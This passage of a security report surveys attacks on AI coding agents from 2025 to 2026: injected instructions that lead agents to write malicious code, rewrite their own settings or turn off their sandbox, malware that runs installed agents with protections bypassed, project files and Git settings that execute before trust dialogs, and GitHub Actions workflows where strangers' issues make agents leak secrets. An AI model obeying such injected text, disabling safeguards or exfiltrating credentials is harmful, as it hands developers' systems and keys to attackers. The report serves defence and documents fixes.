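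In another test relevant to file permissions, the researchers changed the injected instruction to have the agent write the malicious commands into the project's main program instead of running them in the terminal. In 277 of 314 attempts on one Python project, the resulting file contained malicious code. A developer who later ran the program as part of normal work would also run that code. Protecting settings files would not prevent this attack, because it doesn't involve them. To avoid or limit the damage, the developer would have to notice the code in review or run the program somewhere with little to steal.

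GitHub's own testing in August 2025 was consistent with these results. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the hardest to trick of the models he tested with Copilot, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that people still needed to monitor the agent's actions carefully.

All of these rates are for products and models from 2025. Liu, Zhao and colleagues returned to the subject in May 2026 in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, but they repeated the earlier figures instead of testing newer versions. Goel's experiment and Anthropic's commissioned test came later, but neither repeated the AIShellJack setup, so they cannot show how much Cursor and Copilot have improved since.

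### Nx: malware that used the victim's own agent

Attackers soon found a way to use coding agents that did not depend on an injection. On August 26, 2025, someone published infected versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own post-mortem, traces the theft to three weaknesses in the project's GitHub Actions workflows:

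- A job that checked the titles of pull requests used the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger and inserted the title into a shell script.
- The job's token could change the repository. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023, but had not updated existing ones.
- Anyone with a suitable token could start the publishing job through GitHub's programming interface.

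The attacker opened a pull request whose title contained shell commands. Those commands ran in the privileged job and took its token. The attacker used that token to create a branch containing an altered build script and start the publishing job on it. The publishing job held the token for Nx's npm account, and the altered script sent it to the attacker. The attacker then published to npm directly, bypassing the Nx team's release process.

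The packages contained an install script, which npm still ran by default in 2025. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that the script worked on Linux and macOS and searched for cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), and GitHub and npm credentials. The script also tried to use AI tools already on the machine. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) names Gemini, Claude and Amazon Q, and says the malware started them with an option that bypassed their protections. The malware then used the victim's GitHub login to upload what it found to a public repository. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, described this as the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft.

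The install script already ran with the developer's rights, so it could give the agent instructions and command-line options just as the user could, without tricking the agent or editing a settings file. The harness has no way to detect whether a person or a script supplied them. An approval prompt protects the user from the agent, but it does little against another program that can start the agent without the prompt.

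The AI tools may not have added much to the damage. Datadog Security Labs reports that the first phase exposed more than 2,000 unique secrets, but the malware also searched for files with ordinary code. Strumpflohner says only that the malware attempted to use AI tools. These tools give an attacker flexibility, because a written request can cover places that the programmer didn't think to list. For example, the AIShellJack team saw Cursor narrow an inefficient search for cloud credentials without further instructions.

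The infected packages were available for four hours by Nx's count, or just over five by Kurmi's. They lacked the provenance signature that links a release to its build pipeline. This helped the Nx team recognise them, but npm still installs unsigned packages. Strumpflohner identifies one critical mistake, which was that anyone who got into the repository could publish to npm. Afterwards the team stopped using a stored npm token and switched to trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from an approved pipeline. A person must now approve each release with a second authentication factor, and every outside contributor's job needs approval before it runs.

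### Protecting the settings, and what went wrong in Kiro

The obvious remedy is to stop the agent from changing its own settings. Rehberger prefers having a person approve every file change before it is written to disk. That would cover source code as well as settings, but it would also add to the prompts that users already approve by reflex. A compromise is to let the agent edit ordinary files freely and require approval for sensitive ones. The history of Kiro, a coding editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows how this can fail.

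Rehberger tested Kiro on July 15, 2025, the day AWS released it. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes two ways an injected instruction could cause Kiro to run a command. The agent could add a wildcard to the project's list of trusted commands, or it could add an MCP server, which Kiro started as soon as it saved the configuration file. AWS responded within weeks with version 0.1.42.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an October security bulletin, says that the new version asks for confirmation in Supervised mode. In Autopilot mode, Kiro's default, the agent could still write the files without asking. The bulletin also says that the attack required local access to the system. Rehberger had described a remote attacker who only needs to control something Kiro reads, which fits the mechanism better. In a 2026 bulletin on another Kiro flaw, AWS likewise referred to remote actors who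 have not logged in.

The gap in Autopilot mode was still there the following February. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes an attack that the security firm Intezer developed with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. The researchers hid instructions in a web page that looked like ordinary documentation. When Kiro fetched the page, the agent added an entry to the MCP configuration, and Kiro reloaded the file and started the attacker's program. The user had approved only the fetch. Kiro sometimes showed a pop-up about the changed configuration, but it reloaded the file whatever the user answered.

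The attack worked within one or two attempts. However, the user in the demonstration told Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions, which helps an attacker more than asking for a summary. A more careful request might have lowered the success rate, but the file would still have been unprotected whenever an injection succeeded.

Rehberger had advised AWS to move sensitive options, such as the list of trusted commands, from the project to the user's own profile. This prevents a repository from supplying those options, as it could in several other tools. But the MCP file in the Intezer attack was already in the user's home folder, which didn't protect it because the agent could write there too.

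AWS told the researchers in April 2026 that it had released a fix, and they confirmed that version 0.11.130 was safe. AWS did not assign the flaw a CVE number, so a company that searches for outdated software by CVE number could miss vulnerable copies. The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026) distinguishes this flaw from CVE-2026-10591, which the security firm Cymulate found. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) explains that the agent could write to files such as the editor's task list, and a task could then run when someone opened the folder. AWS fixed that flaw in version 0.11.

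A harness can check either when the agent writes to a sensitive file or when the new settings take effect. The first check requires a complete list of sensitive files, and vendors repeatedly missed some. It also has to recognise those files under any name. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Wiz found six assistants in which a malicious repository could disguise a write to a file outside the project. The second check works no matter how the file was changed. Kiro's pop-up appeared at about the time the settings took effect and could have stopped the Intezer attack if Kiro had waited for an answer. Such a prompt would also be rare enough that users might read it.

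A sandbox can block the write itself if the agent can't turn the sandbox off. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reported in September that text from an attacker could lead agents in DeepSeek's harness to turn off their sandbox without approval. Versions 0.1.2-alpha.2 and later fix the flaw.

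## Project files that ran commands before the user agreed, July 2025 to September 2026

In the attacks on Copilot, Cursor and Kiro, an injected instruction had to get the model to write a settings file. An attacker who supplies the whole project can include that file in advance. The harness reads it when the session opens and acts on it, sometimes before the user has typed anything. The user's main protection is then the trust dialog, which helps only if the harness waits for the answer before acting on the file.

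Many of the published cases concern Claude Code. This is probably due as much to scrutiny as to the product's quality, because several research teams closely examined how it starts up and Anthropic issued advisories for a number of the flaws they found. Some other vendors fixed similar flaws without announcing them.

### Hooks, helper programs and a redirected key

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security firm Check Point found in Claude Code. All three involved `.claude/settings.json`, Claude Code's shared project file, which reviewers tend to read less carefully than code.

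Check Point researchers first tested a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they ran Claude Code in the project, the trust dialog warned that it might execute files "with your permission", which they took to mean that another prompt would follow, as it did for shell commands. They accepted, and the calculator opened at once. The hook ran only after they accepted, but the dialog had not mentioned hooks. Check Point reported this on July 21, 2025, and Anthropic completed a fix on August 26 that made the warning more explicit but did not add a separate prompt for each hook.

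The new dialog also warned that commands in `.mcp.json`, the file where a project lists its MCP servers, might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu expected this warning to deter many victims, so they looked for a way to start a server without consent. Claude Code had two settings that approved a project's MCP servers in advance, one for all of them and one for servers listed by name. With these, a team didn't have to approve the same database tool on every laptop. But a repository's own settings file could include these settings, so whoever defined a server could also approve it. When the researchers tried this, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust dialog.

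They reported the bypass on September 3, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on September 22. MITRE's record, *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), lists Claude Code 1.0.111 as the first safe version. Claude Code now starts a project's MCP servers only after the user approves them, whatever the repository's settings contain.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, leaked a credential without running any command. A project's settings could define environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which sets the address where Claude Code sends its requests. The researchers pointed it at a program on their own machine that recorded the traffic. Claude Code sent several requests before they had answered the trust dialog. The requests included file names and recent commit messages, and every one carried the researchers' full API key, the secret that identifies a customer's account and lets Anthropic bill it. An attacker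 could therefore put their own server's address in a repository and collect a developer's key as soon as the developer started Claude Code there.

One developer's key could also expose a whole team's files. Anthropic's developer console groups API keys into workspaces, and stored files belong to the workspace rather than to the key that uploaded them. A thief with any key in the workspace could delete colleagues' files or add new ones. Reading the files took an extra step, because users can't download files that a user uploaded, though they can download files that Claude's code execution tool creates. Donenfeld and Vanunu used the key to ask Claude for a copy of an uploaded file, then downloaded the copy, which was identical to the original.

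They thought the download rule was probably a design choice and not a security control, since someone who can upload a file usually has it already. That reasoning fails once someone steals the key. The damage would depend on what the team kept in the workspace, but even if the workspace were empty, the thief could spend the account's credit.

Check Point reported the leak on October 28, 2025, and dates the fix to December 28. Users who updated promptly were probably safe before then. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* lists version 2.0.65 as the first safe one, and according to Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, a later version, 2.0.71, had fixed some other flaws by December 16. Anthropic's fix was to send no requests until the user has accepted the trust dialog.

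### What a harness does before it has an answer

A clearer warning might have helped with the hooks, because they ran after the user had answered, but it could not have helped with the MCP servers or the API key. Anthropic had to change the order of Claude Code's startup steps to fix those.

In the safest order, the harness first shows the dialog using only its own files and the user's. After the user accepts, it reads the project's settings, starts the programs they name and contacts the network. But developers add conveniences to startup one at a time, such as showing the current branch or loading a key, and each can use the project's files before the dialog appears.

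Even reading a configuration value before the user agrees can be dangerous. Claude Code used to read the user's email address from the project's Git configuration and insert it into a shell command. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) explains that an attacker who controlled that configuration could replace the address with shell commands. Anthropic fixed this ordinary shell command injection flaw in version 1.0.105.

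A later flaw affected how Claude Code decided whether to show the dialog. Git lets a developer keep several working copies of one repository, called worktrees, and each has a small file pointing back to the main copy. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) reports that Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used that file to decide whether the user had already trusted a project, but did not check its contents. A malicious repository could use the file to point to a folder the victim had already trusted, and Claude Code would then skip the dialog and run the repository's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder, which makes a mass attack harder but is less of an obstacle within a company whose laptops all have the same layout. Version 2.1.84 fixed the flaw.

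Starting a harmless program can still run a project's code. Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, accepts plugins from the project it is working on. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), those plugins could run before Claude Code's trust dialog on machines with Yarn 3.0 or later, until Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.39. Nizry found two cases in which the project's settings could run code more directly, by naming a script for fetching an API key or by defining a hook for a particular event. Claude Code ran both before the user had agreed to anything. Version 2.0.71 delayed them until after the dialog.

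### GitSpawn and the program named in a Git setting

On September 1, 2026, the firm Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. All eight came from commands such as `git status` and `git diff`, which the harness routinely runs when a session opens or the user starts a code review. It runs them to find out which branch it is on and which files have changed.

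Git can be slow to check every file in a large project. The `core.fsmonitor` setting speeds this up by naming a helper program that tracks which files have changed. Git reads the setting from `.git/config`, a file inside the project folder, and runs whatever command the setting contains. An attacker who controls that file can therefore choose a program, which the agent's harness starts when it runs a harmless-looking Git query.

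The agent's usual controls don't cover this. The harness calls Git itself, so there is no tool call from the model for an approval prompt to stop. OpenAI's description of the flaw in Codex, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), confirms that the helper ran outside the sandbox with the user's privileges. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* adds that in Hermes Agent the helper could also read any API keys the user had configured for model providers.

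The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the command ran before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, before the user logged in to Qwen Code, and at the first keystroke in Grok Build. In goose, it ran when the user asked for a code review, before goose contacted a model.

Four of the eight flaws still worked when Manifold retested them on the day of publication:

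| Tool | Status on September 1, 2026 | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 of the command-line version, and in the desktop apps | |
| Cursor | Fixed, with no advisory | |
| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed in 2.1.196 | Versions from 2.1.263 contain a setting that turns off the helper |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Unpatched in 2.1.252 | No confirmed fix |
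| Hermes Agent | Unpatched in 0.21.0 | Fix added to the source code on September 2 |
| Qwen Code | Unpatched in 0.22.3 | No fix reported |
| Grok Build | Unpatched in 1.0.13 | No fix reported |

According to HOL's *CVE-2026-71963*, the newest numbered release of Hermes Agent was still 0.21.0 when the fix went into the source code. Someone who installed that release would still have had the flaw, so users need a version that includes the September 2 fix.

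It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has fixed the cloud review flaw in Claude Code, which affects `claude ultrareview`, a paid command that has code reviewed on Anthropic's servers. For *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, grith, a company that sells a monitoring tool for agents, examined copies of Claude Code from version 2.1.263 onward. It found text that blanks `core.fsmonitor` when Claude Code calls Git, and inferred that Anthropic had added this protection after Manifold's last test. But the developer paddo (2026) notes in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that the cloud review flaw uses a different Git setting, which Manifold has not named. Blanking `core.fsmonitor` therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has fixed the cloud review flaw.

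### How the folder has to arrive

The attacker's `.git/config` reaches the developer only if someone copies the whole project folder, including its `.git` directory, for example as a ZIP archive, through a shared drive or on a USB stick. An ordinary `git clone` does not carry the attack, because it copies the project's files and history but creates a new `.git/config` on the developer's machine.

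This rules out the simplest attack, in which a stranger publishes a project and waits for people to clone it. A malicious project could still arrive in ordinary ways, such as in an archive that a client sends to a contractor or a synchronized folder that colleagues share. The fake recruiters who asked job applicants to clone a repository could have sent them an archive instead. HOL found no public evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in Hermes Agent, and OpenCVE gives the Codex flaw less than a 1% estimated chance of exploitation.

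Cloning a project can also bring in hostile Git settings. *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* (Steven, 2022) describes one method that uses a bare repository, which contains Git's own data without a separate set of working files. A project can hold a bare repository among its ordinary files, so cloning the project also copies that repository and its settings. If Git later runs inside the bare repository's folder, it can apply those settings. Git 2.38 added an option, `safe.bareRepository`, that stops Git from using such embedded repositories, but users have to turn it on.

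Some commentary on GitSpawn recommended the same option. grith tested it on Git 2.43.0 with a project that arrived as a complete folder, and the attacker's helper still ran. The helper didn't run when grith blanked `core.fsmonitor` for that one command. The option works as designed, but GitSpawn uses a normal repository with nothing hidden inside it.

Occasionally cloning is unsafe because of a flaw in Git. Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) reported one in November, CVE-2026-111760. It affected recursive clones, which also fetch any repositories nested inside the main one. An extremely long file path could pass Git's safety checks, and Git would then write the file under a different, shorter name. An attacker could use this to make Git load malicious settings or hooks during the clone. Git 2.56.1 and updates to several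 older series fix the flaw, but some programs bundle their own copy of Git and need a separate update.

### A flaw that code editors had already fixed

Coding agents had the same kind of flaw that editors had fixed about five years earlier. Sonar, the code-analysis company where Nizry works, had shown that many programs, including add-ons that display the current branch in a terminal, ran Git automatically in whatever folder the user opened. One of them was Visual Studio Code, which ran `git status` before the user had answered its trust dialog. Microsoft fixed this flaw (CVE-2021-43891) in version 1.63.1, which runs no Git commands until the user trusts the folder. JetBrains fixed the equivalent flaw in its editors (CVE-2022-24346) in version 2021.3.1.

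Git did not change how it treats dangerous settings in a project's configuration, and Steven records that its maintainers had no plans to do so, because the settings work as designed. Their position is defensible, since people use `core.fsmonitor` on large projects, but it means that every program that calls Git must protect itself.

Anthropic has repeatedly had to change Claude Code to stop project files from running commands before the user agrees. Version 2.0.34, released on November 5, 2025, stopped running `git status` before the trust dialog. Nizry then examined version 2.0.50 and found that it still ran five other Git commands before the dialog. None of them triggered `core.fsmonitor`, and several other settings he tried also had no effect. He eventually found that `git log` can be set to check commit signatures and that a project can specify the program that checks them. A repository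 with one signed commit and a substitute program could therefore run code before the dialog. Version 2.0.71 fixed this.

Manifold found that the original problem had returned in version 2.1.193, released on June 25, 2026, which again let a project's `core.fsmonitor` command run at startup. Manifold reported this the next day. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of another from the same day and released a fix within about three days. Users had little chance of learning about any of this from Anthropic's release notes, where paddo found no mention of Git or the trust dialog in the entries for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 or any later version up to early September.

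paddo attributes the recurring trouble to the kind of fix that Anthropic chose. Microsoft made Visual Studio Code wait for trust before it ran Git at all. Anthropic's later fixes let Claude Code run Git early but remove dangerous settings from each call. A programmer who adds a feature that calls Git has to remember to remove them again. The cloud review command arrived after Nizry's findings, and it did not remove the setting that Manifold later used.

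A list of dangerous settings is also hard to complete. On September 1, OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex, each for a different Git setting and credited to a different research group. The next month, GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) described a similar flaw in a desktop Git program for people who work with coding agents. The program's developers had blocked four ways for a project to run commands through Git but missed filters, which are programs that Git runs to convert a file's contents before comparing or saving it. A project can give its filter any name and assign it to any file, so there is no single setting to block. The program's source code already contained a comment about the gap. The developers have since fixed it in version 2.21.0 of the desktop program and 1.39.3 of the npm package.

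Removing settings has the advantage of working when there is no trust dialog. paddo tried the `core.fsmonitor` attack against Claude Code 2.1.259 in an unattended run, in a folder that had never been trusted, and the planted script did not start. A harness that relied only on the dialog would have had no approval step to hold the script back. Removing settings also protects a user who accepts the dialog to read a client's code and does not know that a Git setting can name a program to run.

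The two fixes are worth combining. Waiting to run Git until the user trusts the folder blocks every Git setting at once, including those nobody has thought to list, and is the better default on a laptop. Eclipse Foundation's *Arbitrary code execution via untrusted git repository configuration* describes this approach in Theia, a platform for building code editors, which has not run Git commands in untrusted folders since version 1.70.0. After the user agrees, or in an unattended run, the harness still needs to neutralize the settings. The Hermes Agent developers did this in shared code instead of fixing each call separately, and tested it on ten ways a project could automatically start a program. They found that comparing files safely took two Git options, because each blocked only one of two routes.

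### Disputes over whether these are vulnerabilities

Vendors disagreed about whether such reports described security flaws. OpenAI published CVEs, and OpenCVE lists the `core.fsmonitor` flaw with a severity score of 7.3 out of 10. xAI closed Manifold's report on Grok Build as a duplicate of one from July 1. It had labeled the earlier report "informative", which in bug-reporting programs means that no security fix is needed. Manifold contacted the Hermes Agent developers six times through five channels before publication but received no assessment.

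Five of Manifold's reports duplicated earlier ones. grith takes this as a sign that vendors had read about a problem and not fixed it. That fits Grok Build and the cloud review command, but not Claude Code's startup flaw, which Anthropic patched within days. The duplicates are better evidence that several people were finding the same flaws independently, in which case attackers could probably find them too.

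The clearest dispute concerned Cursor, where the commands could arrive in an ordinary clone of a repository. Cursor's command-line agent can work in a fresh worktree, which keeps its changes apart from the developer's own files. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* explains, a new worktree contains no built software, so Cursor ran a setup step. It read the commands for that step from a file in the repository and passed them directly to a shell before the user had seen the trust prompt. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the user had turned it on.

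Manifold reported this on July 20, 2026. Three days later Cursor released a build that ran the setup step only after the trust prompt. It then closed the report as informative, without publishing an advisory. Cursor explained that the victim had to clone or open a malicious repository, and that the report had not demonstrated a way around workspace trust. Manifold replied that people use Cursor to work on repositories they have cloned. It also pointed to CVE-2025-64109, an earlier Cursor flaw that had the same precondition and received a severity score of 8.8.

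Manifold has the stronger argument. If a command runs before the trust prompt, an attacker doesn't need to bypass the prompt, and Cursor's fix was to make the command wait for it. Without an advisory, people using older builds had no particular reason to update. The fix was also incomplete. According to Manifold, the setup step still ran outside the sandbox in builds available in August, so the sandbox didn't cover that step even for developers who had accepted the trust prompt and turned the sandbox on. Cursor has an option to skip the setup step.

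Cursor was slower to deal with a flaw in its Windows version. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that when Cursor opened a project, it looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder. A repository could therefore include its own program under Git's name, and Cursor would run it. The security firm Mindgard had reported the flaw on December 15, 2025, but when Mindgard published the details seven months later, Cursor had released neither a patch nor an advisory.

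## Build pipelines that let strangers instruct an agent, December 2025 to August 2026

GitSpawn requires a developer to open the wrong folder, but on a build service an outsider can start the agent without the developer's help. Many projects run a coding agent in GitHub Actions whenever someone opens an issue (a public bug report or request), so that it can label the issue, answer it or propose a fix. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in most public projects, and the agent reads it unsupervised.

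A runner's secrets may include the job's GitHub token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for other services (Microsoft, 2026). Even a job that only labels issues usually has a paid API key for the model. In a public project the workflow file is also public, so an attacker can check which tools and secrets the agent has before writing the issue.

Attackers have already tried this. Microsoft found that someone had opened an issue in a copy of a large documentation project, asking the project's agent to add "diagnostic telemetry". The agent found the right page and added an invisible image tag, which would have stolen visitors' login sessions if the change had reached the live site. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test the method.

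### PromptPwnd and Google's own repository

In December 2025 the security company Aikido named this kind of attack PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a workflow that puts the text of an issue, pull request or commit into the agent's prompt. The model follows an instruction in that text and uses a tool with access to the project's secrets. It then writes the secrets somewhere public on GitHub, such as the issue itself. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar addresses doesn't stop this, because the job needs to contact GitHub.

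One vulnerable workflow belonged to Google, which used Gemini CLI to sort issues in Gemini CLI's own repository. The workflow stored each issue's title and body in environment variables, the usual fix for shell command injection, but then inserted the same text into the prompt.

The agent's tool list contained `echo`, which prints text, and three GitHub commands for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The agent also had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Daelman tested the workflow in a private copy with test credentials. He disguised his instructions as extra project guidance, and the model edited the issue to include the credentials. In the real repository, anyone could have read credentials exposed this way. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

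Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, found the same pattern in at least five Fortune 500 companies. Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows had a confirmed route to an attack.

### Default protections and the settings that remove them

An action is a reusable step in a GitHub workflow, and each of the three vendors publishes one that runs its agent. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found Anthropic's action in more than 12,000 public workflows and Google's in more than 1,000. Their defaults differ considerably:

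| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a run | Users with write access to the repository | Users with write access to the repository | Anyone who can trigger the workflow |
| Setting that admits everyone | `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` | `allow-users: "*"` | None needed |
| Default tools | File editing, git commands, pushing changes | File editing in the project, a sandboxed shell | File editing, a limited shell, pushing changes, pull requests |
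| GitHub token | A token from Anthropic's GitHub app that can change code and issues, unless the workflow supplies another | The job's token, with the permissions the workflow sets | The token the workflow supplies |

Setting one option to an asterisk removes the main protection in Claude Code's GitHub action. Daelman found that an attacker could then almost always steal a privileged GitHub token. The attack worked even when the workflow didn't put the issue's text in the prompt, because Claude could fetch the issue with its own tools. *Security*, Anthropic's documentation for the action, calls the option risky and tells maintainers to use the job's automatic token, which expires when the job ends. It warns against using a long-lived personal token, because an attacker might recover it piece by piece over many runs.

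Codex's second protection is the default `drop-sudo` setting, which removes administrator rights before Codex starts so that it can't read the OpenAI key in another process's memory, according to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*. Daelman therefore considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if the maintainer has both admitted outsiders and weakened this setting. Changing it to `unsafe`, which Windows runners require, removes the protection. Codex also keeps its administrator rights under `read-only`, although the name sounds stricter than the default, and OpenAI warns against relying on that value alone to protect secrets. Admitting everyone also lets strangers spend the project's OpenAI credit, whatever the other settings are.

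Google's action has no built-in check on who can start it, so if a maintainer sets it to run on new issues, any GitHub user can start it unless the maintainer adds a check. Wiz lists GitHub's AI Inference action in the same group. By default, that action can't run commands or edit files, but setting `enable-github-mcp: true` gives the model GitHub tools.

A logging option can also reveal secrets. With `show_full_output: true`, Claude Code's GitHub action writes the output of every tool to the run's log, which anyone can read in a public project. GitHub's debug mode turns this option on automatically. In Wiz's test, Claude recognised that a file contained credentials, but only after reading it, which had already put the contents in the log.

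### Checks that trusted the wrong account

RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, reports that Claude Code's default check on who could start a run let through any account whose name ended in `[bot]`. GitHub gives such names to GitHub Apps, programs that act under their own accounts. The check relied on the assumption that a project's owners had installed these Apps, but an App can open issues in any public repository. An attacker could register one, use it to open an issue, and start workflows in which Claude Code ran a prepared prompt. RyotaK reported this on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

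Anthropic was running such a workflow in the action's own repository. A malicious issue could lead Claude to copy the runner's environment variables into the issue. Those variables included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with permission to change the action, and the change would reach the projects that used it.

The next day, RyotaK reported a problem with Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues. It included `allowed_non_write_users: "*"`, so maintainers who copied it also admitted everyone. Anthropic's documentation said to use this option only with very limited permissions, and gave `issues: write` as an example. RyotaK showed how an attacker could turn that permission into control of the repository:

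1. The attacker opens an issue that leads the sorting agent to print its GitHub token in the run's public summary.
2. A trusted user mentions Claude in another issue, which starts a second workflow. The attacker uses the stolen token to edit that issue before Claude reads it.
3. The second workflow accepts the run because a trusted user started it. Claude reads the attacker's text and reveals credentials for a token that can change the project's code.

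Anthropic turned off the public summary by default and made the action ignore text that someone edits after the run is triggered. It also restricted the GitHub commands Claude could use in its own workflow and removed secrets from the environment of the programs Claude starts. RyotaK says version 1.0.94 of the action has the fixes. By then attackers had exploited a similar setting in the workflow of Cline, another coding agent. RyotaK still advises against allowing users without write access, and says he has reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permissions.

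Wiz found related problems when maintainers allowed bots to trigger the agent. `allow-bots: true` in Codex and `allowed_bots: "*"` in Claude Code both let in a stranger's App. Naming one bot was safer, but Claude Code checked only the name, so an attacker could register an App under that name if it was free. An attacker could also use a comment to make Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, act on the attacker's pull request. The run then appeared to come from Dependabot, a new version of Hardy's confused deputy. OpenAI added a narrower option for allowing individual bots and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic changed its documentation to warn that allowed bots can trigger the agent without write access.

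Checking the right person isn't enough if the text can change afterwards. In *Claude Code Action Bug*, Sood described another mismatch of this kind in version 1.0.185 of Claude Code's action. When someone added a label to an issue, the action checked permissions against one event but used a different event to decide which comments were old enough to include. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10.

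### Secrets in a neighbouring process

In April 2026 Aonan Guan published attacks on agents from three vendors, under the name Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with assisting him. Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control* (2026), gives these routes and rewards:

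| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Where the secrets appeared | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Comment on the pull request | $100 |
| Gemini CLI action | Issue title and comments | Comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Hidden comment in an issue | File in a new pull request | $500 |

The Copilot attack got past three protections that GitHub had built around the model. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell commands, but the main program and an MCP server still had them, and a shell command could inspect those processes. GitHub also scanned each commit for credentials, so the agent encoded them in a form the scanner didn't recognise. The firewall allowed connections to GitHub, where the agent sent the file. A developer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but GitHub's normal view of the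 issue showed only a harmless request.

Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code's action. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the file-reading tool ran inside the main process and could read that process's environment. In Microsoft's test, the injected text described the task as a compliance review and had Claude remove the start of the key before printing it. This avoided both GitHub's scanner and the model's refusal to reveal a credential. Anthropic fixed the flaw on May 5, 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it. The fix, in Claude Code 2.1.128, prevents the tool from reading certain system files.

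Anthropic first responded to Guan more narrowly, by blocking `ps`, a command that lists running processes, but Guan points out that other commands can retrieve the same information. He recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not.

The attack through a pull request title works only if the maintainer has chosen a privileged trigger such as `pull_request_target`, because the ordinary trigger withholds secrets from outsiders' changes. Issues have no equivalent protection, and Wiz lists new issues and issue comments among the events that let outsiders start jobs with access to secrets.

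Anthropic rated the flaw in its action 9.4 out of 10 but told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue. It reopened the report after Guan showed it code from Copilot that was meant to prevent this kind of leak, and later called the problem an architectural limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* notes that Anthropic updated its documentation but did not publish an advisory or assign a CVE number. According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a VentureBeat report from April, none of the three vendors had done either by then.

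### Novee and the vendors' own defaults

In August 2026, Novee Security presented further attacks at the Black Hat conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single issue opened by an outsider could compromise automated workflows using agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to SC Media, the possible results include running code on the runner, stealing credentials and changing the repository. The published advisories for two of the products describe mistakes in the software that a careful maintainer could not have seen in the workflow file.

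Google had published its advisory on April 24, crediting Elad Meged of Novee and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) records two flaws in Gemini CLI, with a combined severity of 10 out of 10. In unattended runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted whatever folder it was working in, so a pull request could include settings that caused the runner to execute the attacker's code.

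The second flaw affected the `--yolo` mode, which skips approval prompts. Gemini CLI ignored the details of its tool list in that mode, so a maintainer who meant to allow only `echo` allowed every shell command. Google had recommended a strict list for workflows that sort strangers' issues, but the list did not protect some maintainers who followed that advice. Google fixed both flaws in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its action.

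The advisory for Claude Code concerned a way to send data out through its tool for fetching web pages, which was allowed to contact any page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that these requests needed no approval, even if the maintainer's list of allowed tools would have blocked them. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, so an injected instruction could make Claude request files from the attacker's repositories in a pattern that encoded a secret. The attacker could then recover the secret from the download counts. Antigravity's default list of sites had the same weakness.

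The Hugging Face flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. Its severity score was only 6.0, partly because the attacker also needed a successful prompt injection. That requirement is easy to meet in a workflow that gives Claude every new issue to read.

### Responsibility for an unsafe option

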